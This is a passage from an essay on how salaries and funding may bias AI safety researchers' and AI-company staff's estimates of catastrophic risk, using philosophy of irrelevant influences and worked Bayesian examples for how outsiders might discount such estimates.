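Among these studies, LEAP comes closest to such a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters weren't chosen for careers in AI, yet their average rose more, which suggests that news about AI was changing minds. But the question was about AI's importance rather than its danger, and the experts had entered their fields before the panel began.

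People who leave the field could help test the maintenance claim. Those who left for an unrelated reason, such as a family move, would be the most useful, because including people who left after losing their belief would make the job seem to have influenced beliefs more than it did. Researchers would need to ask them for their estimates again a year or two later, after they had reconsidered the evidence. If their estimates fell compared with those of similar people who stayed, a fall to below 10% would support the maintenance claim, and a smaller fall would support the inflation claim. If their estimates didn't fall, the old incentive might still be affecting them, as it did the advisers in Chen and Gesche's experiment.

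A sudden loss of funding is another chance to test whether money influences researchers' beliefs, because the researchers didn't choose to give up the money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its charitable fund, which had supported work on AI risk, could no longer pay grants it had promised. The collapse provided no new evidence about whether AI was dangerous. If the researchers who lost grants became less worried about AI than similar researchers with other funders, the money had probably been influencing them.

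The comparison group is essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which could have changed everyone's estimates. Even with a comparison group, the result would be hard to interpret. Researchers who lost their grants could still apply to other donors and hope for a career in the field, so they still had a reason to sound worried.

Such a study also needs estimates from before the collapse. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected its last forecasts at the end of October 2022, days earlier. Any of its experts who held FTX grants would have had a recent estimate on record, as would colleagues who answered the same questions and kept their funding. None of the studies described here used the collapse in this way or followed people into or out of the field. The next opportunity may come if AI companies list on the stock market and their shareholders give more to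 safety research. Researchers could prepare by recording people's estimates and sources of income now.

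## How far an estimate should be discounted

If incentives may have raised a researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, both the researcher and an outsider who hears it need to decide how much to lower it. The researcher can recheck the evidence but has trouble seeing their own bias, while the outsider often sees the incentive clearly but can't judge the evidence.

### When a belief turns out to be convenient

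In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. He later realised that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements (roughly, those true by meaning alone and those true because of how the world is). Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he held his view because of where he had studied.

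Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses Cohen's case to ask when such a discovery should change someone's mind. An irrelevant influence is anything that has influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. A safety researcher's salary could be one, and so could almost anything else in a person's history. Irrelevant influences therefore can't all be reasons for doubt, or we would have to doubt nearly everything.

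Vavova separates the troubling cases from the harmless ones with a thought experiment. A participant watches a short video, reads data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and concludes that it works. The experimenters then reveal that half the participants' videos contained subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues read the data as the cues suggested. They won't say who was in which half. The participant can't reasonably answer, "Pet therapy works, and I believe it works, so I must have been in the half without cues." The participant has a 50% chance of having misread the data. The experimenter could also be under some hidden influence, but has no particular reason to think so.

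Vavova derives the Good Independent Reason Principle from this. People must revise their confidence in a belief, as far as they can, to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. So Ruth, the invented researcher who would now believe in the danger either because of the argument or because of her job, can't answer the doubt about her belief by rereading the argument and finding it convincing again. But a standing offer of an equally good job outside the field would be reassuring, whether or not AI is dangerous.

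The principle doesn't require Ruth to prove that she is unbiased. A stricter rule would require people to lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. Vavova rejects that rule because it leads towards general scepticism. A critic who says only that Ruth hasn't ruled out bias from her salary has given her no reason to revise her estimate.

How much Ruth should revise her estimate depends on how likely her job is to have distorted her judgment, and by how much. If she says 30%, and thinks there is an even chance that her job has raised this from a fair 20%, she should say about 25%. If she thinks the chance is only one in ten, she should say 29%. A researcher whose funder prefers modest estimates, as Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy did, might instead have reason to revise upwards. Someone who can't tell which way an influence has pushed them may not be able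 to correct for it.

### Convenience as higher-order evidence

Does Ruth have a good independent reason to suspect herself? Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* argues that the convenience of a belief is such a reason. One example is a billionaire who would gain enormously if governments abolished income tax, and who has sincerely concluded, after studying the arguments, that income tax is theft.

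Motivated reasoning is common, even among educated and sophisticated people, and it would lead the billionaire to exactly this belief. If he reasoned fairly instead, it is a coincidence that he arrived at the belief that suits him best. The convenience of his belief is therefore some evidence of motivated reasoning, and so some evidence that his arguments are weaker than he thinks. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has reasoned rather than about the question itself. Worsnip concludes that the billionaire should lower his confidence but may not have to give up the belief.

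The argument applies better to some AI researchers than to others. People who already fear AI have an obvious reason to look for jobs in AI safety, which explains why their jobs suit their beliefs. Mei can't explain the match this way, because she took her job first and came to believe in the danger afterwards. But the convenience of their beliefs could still count against people who feared AI before they were hired, if every new result since then has seemed to them to support the work they are paid to do. Worsnip makes a similar point about a judge whose readings of the law keep matching her politics, since a long run of coincidences is much harder to believe than one.

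Joshi's *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* raises a related challenge to political and other beliefs that share certain features, including that being wrong does the believer almost no harm and that the beliefs are subject to social scrutiny. Catastrophe estimates seem to have both features. Nobody loses pay for saying 30% when 15% would have been right, but colleagues notice what a researcher says.

Ruth can't settle the matter by introspection. Ballantyne compares people in her position to a pilot flying above 10,000 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair judgment without the pilot noticing. In one of the physiologist J. S. Haldane's experiments, two scientists in a low-pressure chamber turned blue and could hardly stand, but wrote an indignant note when someone let the air back in. A pilot who has just calculated how much fuel is left shouldn't trust the result because they feel clear-headed,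 but an oxygen detector would help because altitude doesn't impair it. Researchers have nothing so reliable, but they could compare their estimates with ones they recorded before they were hired, or ask someone with no stake in the field to assess the same papers.

### The view that only the original evidence counts

Some philosophers think Ruth should ignore all this. If the evidence about AI supports 30%, she should say 30%. Her salary isn't evidence about AI, so learning that it influenced her doesn't change what she should say. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people whose upbringing inclined them towards what the evidence supports can "count it as a piece of luck".

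Eyal Tal has a more elaborate argument for this position, which Worsnip sets out as a dilemma. If Ruth's estimate is already right for her evidence, a warning about bias is misleading. If her estimate is too high, the warning is unnecessary because the evidence already required her to lower it, so in both cases she should ignore the warning.

Worsnip replies that a warning can be useful to Ruth even if a perfect reasoner wouldn't need it. She doesn't know whether she has weighed the evidence correctly, and the warning may make her take the possibility of a mistake seriously. Vavova makes the same objection with a simpler case. Someone who learns that they believe Portland is the capital of Maine only because of hypnosis should start to doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine.

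Worsnip also argues that if people who have engaged in motivated reasoning tried to follow the rule that only the original evidence counts, almost all of them would keep their beliefs, because they think the evidence supports them. Looking at the evidence again wouldn't help much, since the same bias would affect the second look. Defenders of the rule can reply that this makes it bad advice, not false. Worsnip's full answer depends on a disputed view of what rules about belief are for. But Ruth has to decide what number to publish, so she needs a rule that works for someone who can't see her own bias.

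Silva (2016), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, defends the same side without relying on cases like hypnosis. Suppose Ruth was justified in believing 30%, and in believing that her evidence warranted exactly 30%. She then learns how her job may have influenced her, and lowers her estimate to 28%. Nearly everyone would call this small change reasonable. But if the discovery doesn't affect what she is justified in believing, she can also reasonably keep thinking that her evidence warrants exactly 30%. She would then reasonably hold one estimate while reasonably believing that she ought to hold another, which seems incoherent. Silva concludes that the discovery must have lowered her justification. Opponents would have to say that even the small change was unreasonable, or that people can reasonably be incoherent in this way.

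### When more than one estimate is reasonable

Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) offers a way to accept that higher-order evidence matters and still keep many beliefs that irrelevant influences have produced. Schoenfield starts from permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion, and explains it by saying that people can have different but equally rational standards for weighing evidence. The sceptics and the concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, who started from different assumptions, might be an example. If both groups' standards were rational, their very different estimates may both have been rational too.

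Schoenfield then asks why we should worry when we learn that someone may have drugged us before we solved a logic problem. One explanation is that our answer may well be irrational, and another is that it may well be false. These explanations can lead to different conclusions when the evidence rationally permits two answers. For example, someone raised in a religious community might learn that they would have become an atheist if they had grown up elsewhere. If both positions are rational, this gives them no reason to think they have reasoned badly, though it might seem to give them a reason to think their belief is false.

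Schoenfield argues that the second explanation is too demanding. She imagines a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, considers the arguments about God, and becomes a believer without anyone's influence. If he sets aside his reasoning and knows only that he will reach one of two rational answers, he can't expect to reach the true one. But if he had to give up his belief for that reason, there could be no permissive cases at all. Schoenfield concludes that we should worry about the chance that we have been irrational, so in permissive cases an irrelevant influence gives us no reason to lose much confidence.

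Vavova replies that people with rational standards can still break them. Someone who values consistency may accept inconsistent beliefs out of bias or wishful thinking, and evidence that this has happened is a reason for doubt even if permissivism is true. The reply is especially strong when the influence is an incentive. Most safety researchers would agree that they should look as hard for flaws in alarming papers as in reassuring ones. If Ruth's job makes her search harder in the reassuring papers, she is violating her own standards, and it doesn't matter that other standards would have been rational too.

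Schoenfield accepts that people can break their own standards, and thinks this is more likely when they acquire a belief later in life. People build much of their thinking around beliefs they acquire as children, so those beliefs probably fit with their other standards. A belief acquired in graduate school, like Cohen's, is more likely to conflict with standards the person already had. If this is right, someone who first came to fear AI during a paid fellowship at 25 has more reason to suspect such a conflict than someone who grew up with the idea. This doesn't exempt the founders as a group, because many of them also formed their views as adults, and a childhood belief doesn't guarantee that someone will weigh later evidence fairly.

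### What an outsider should make of a report

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is high, and an unbiased researcher would report high risk with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so a report of high risk raises the outsider's odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

Now assume that half of all researchers would report high risk whatever the evidence, and that the outsider can't tell which half. A randomly chosen researcher will report high risk with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the risk is high, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is low. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the outsider's estimate rises only to about 27%. If every researcher would report high risk regardless, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%.

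| Researchers who would report high risk regardless | Likelihood ratio of a high report | Estimate after a high report | Estimate after a low report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 42% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 21% | 6% |
| All | 1 | 20% | No such reports |

As with the experts who followed the money in the earlier example, this kind of bias can't turn a warning into evidence of safety. But even a little of it makes a warning much weaker evidence of danger, because false alarms are fairly rare when everyone is honest. If a tenth of researchers would raise the alarm whatever the evidence, the chance of a false alarm rises from 20% to 28%.

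A report of low risk from the same group needs no discount, because only researchers who follow the evidence would make one. With half the group biased, such a report has probability 0.1 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low, the same ratio of 1 to 4 as when nobody is biased. Outsiders should therefore take a safety researcher who finds little danger as seriously as a neutral expert, unless that researcher has an incentive to report low risk, such as a job offer from an AI company.

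How an outsider hears of a report also matters. Ballantyne notes that a sensible juror knows that lawyers look for experts who support their side, and may discount an expert's testimony for that reason without thinking the expert biased. A journalist who needs a frightening quotation might choose among AI researchers in the same way. If the journalist can call ten unbiased researchers and prints the first alarming answer, the chance of getting such an answer is almost 100% if the risk is high and still about 89% if it is low. Reading the quotation should therefore raise the outsider's probability that the risk is high only from 20% to 22%, even though the researcher who gave it was honest.

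### Why the present matters more than the origin

An outsider deciding how far to discount a researcher's estimate needs to know what the researcher would say now if the evidence pointed the other way. The maintenance claim is directly relevant to this. If it is true of Carl, who would drop his belief if his pay stopped, he reports high risk even though the evidence alone wouldn't persuade him, so his report deserves little weight.

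How a researcher's belief began matters only as a clue to whether it still responds to evidence. Motivated reasoning played less part in the origin of Henrik's belief than of Mei's, but he never re-examines his argument, so he would probably give the same estimate today whatever had happened in AI. Mei's estimate is better evidence than his if she now tests her argument against each new result.

A researcher's history can still help an outsider who knows nothing else about them. Suppose that an early unpaid essay lowers the chance that its author would report high risk whatever the evidence from 50% to 40%, and that a belief acquired on the job raises it to 60%. After a report of high risk, the outsider's estimate would be 30% if the researcher had written the early essay, 25% if they had acquired the belief on the job, and 27% if their history were unknown. Better evidence about the present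 would matter more. If the researcher had recently lowered their own estimate after a reassuring result, and this made the outsider sure that they follow the evidence, the outsider's estimate after a later report of high risk would be 50%.

An outsider who knew that Ruth's job had inflated her odds by a factor of 1.7 could correct her 30% to 20%, but outsiders will rarely know the factor. If it could be anything from 1 to 3, her fair estimate lies somewhere between 12.5% and 30%, which is still useful information. Changes in her estimate may be easier to interpret than its level. If news moves her from 30% to 40% and her bias stays the same, the factor cancels out of the change in her odds, and the same news would raise a fair estimate from 20% to 28%. But if her job also makes her give alarming news too much weight, the change will be exaggerated as well.

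### The same test for people who build or sell AI

People who earn their living by building AI may have an incentive to report low risk, and the same calculation applies to them in reverse. If half of them would report low risk regardless of the evidence, a reassuring report lowers the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 14%, whereas an unbiased one would have lowered it to 6%. A warning from one of them still raises the estimate to 50%, as much as an unbiased warning would.

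The outsider now hears a safety researcher report high risk and an engineer at an AI company report low risk. If half of each profession would give that same report regardless of the evidence, and the two reach their views independently, the reports cancel out and the estimate stays at 20%. Someone who discounts only the safety researcher ends up at about 9%, and someone who discounts only the engineer ends up at 40%. Their estimates differ only because each accounted for a real conflict of interest on one side and not the other.

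Ballantyne explains why this mistake is so easy to make. People judge others' bias mainly by how they behave, but judge their own by looking inward, where bias usually leaves no trace. They remember trying hard to be fair and take this as a sign that they succeeded. In some experiments, observers thought others more biased than themselves even after reading or hearing detailed reports of what those people had been thinking. People also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, and so conclude that a well-informed opponent must be biased. In one experiment, American and Canadian students saw more self-interest in the US president's decision to invade Iraq if they disagreed with it.

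A fair outsider would ask of both sides whether some factor usually distorts judgment on this subject, whether it applies to this person, and whether anything counteracts it. Ballantyne discusses a man who thinks his son gave the best performance in a school music contest. We would normally discount a father's opinion, but less so if he were a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Having enough savings to quit might also justify a smaller discount for a safety researcher or an engineer, though it wouldn't remove their wish to think their career worthwhile. Sceptics with no connection to industry should face the same test, because a professor who has spent years calling the danger science fiction also has a reputation to protect.

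The direction of the companies' bias is unclear, since frightening stories could help sell AI or put customers off. If a quarter of company staff would report high risk regardless of what they think, another quarter would report low risk regardless, and the rest are honest, the ratio for a warning is 0.65 to 0.35. The outsider's estimate would rise to 32% after a warning and fall to 12% after a reassurance. Both kinds of report are weaker evidence than they would be if all staff were honest, but neither is worthless. An outsider who ignores both, dismissing warnings as marketing and reassurances as self-interest, is assuming that nobody at these companies says what they think.

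### Arguments that readers can check

An outsider who suspects bias can correct an estimate more easily when the researcher gives the steps behind it. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century at 80%, the chance that its goals would conflict with ours at 50%, and the chance that such a conflict would end in catastrophe at 50%. Multiplying these gives 20%. A reader who thinks that incentives have inflated only the second figure can lower it to 25% and keep the other two, which gives 10%. If the researcher had said only "20%", the reader would have had to discount the whole number.

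A researcher's motives hardly matter for any step that readers can verify themselves. For example, rival researchers can rerun a safety test if its code is published. If every safety researcher would argue for high risk whatever the evidence, their conclusions alone would be worthless as evidence. But if a reader finds the argument convincing with probability 0.8 when the risk is high and 0.2 when it is low, then being convinced is evidence for high risk with a likelihood ratio of 4. The conclusion of an equally accurate, unbiased researcher would be just as strong evidence.

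How much a reader can rely on checking an argument depends on how well they can spot a bad one, which is harder when the author is clever and has had years to improve it. Vavova repeats White's observation that able philosophers present compelling cases for their views even when those views are false. If a field produces fifty arguments and its members repeat only the most persuasive, readers will accept more bad ones than they expect. Worsnip adds that motivated reasoning often works by giving some considerations slightly too much weight, and it is very hard to show exactly how much they deserve. Many arguments about AI depend on judgments of this kind, so checking them reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it.

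Readers cannot check evidence that the author has left out. They are more likely to learn about a safety researcher's omissions from someone who is paid to build AI, and vice versa.
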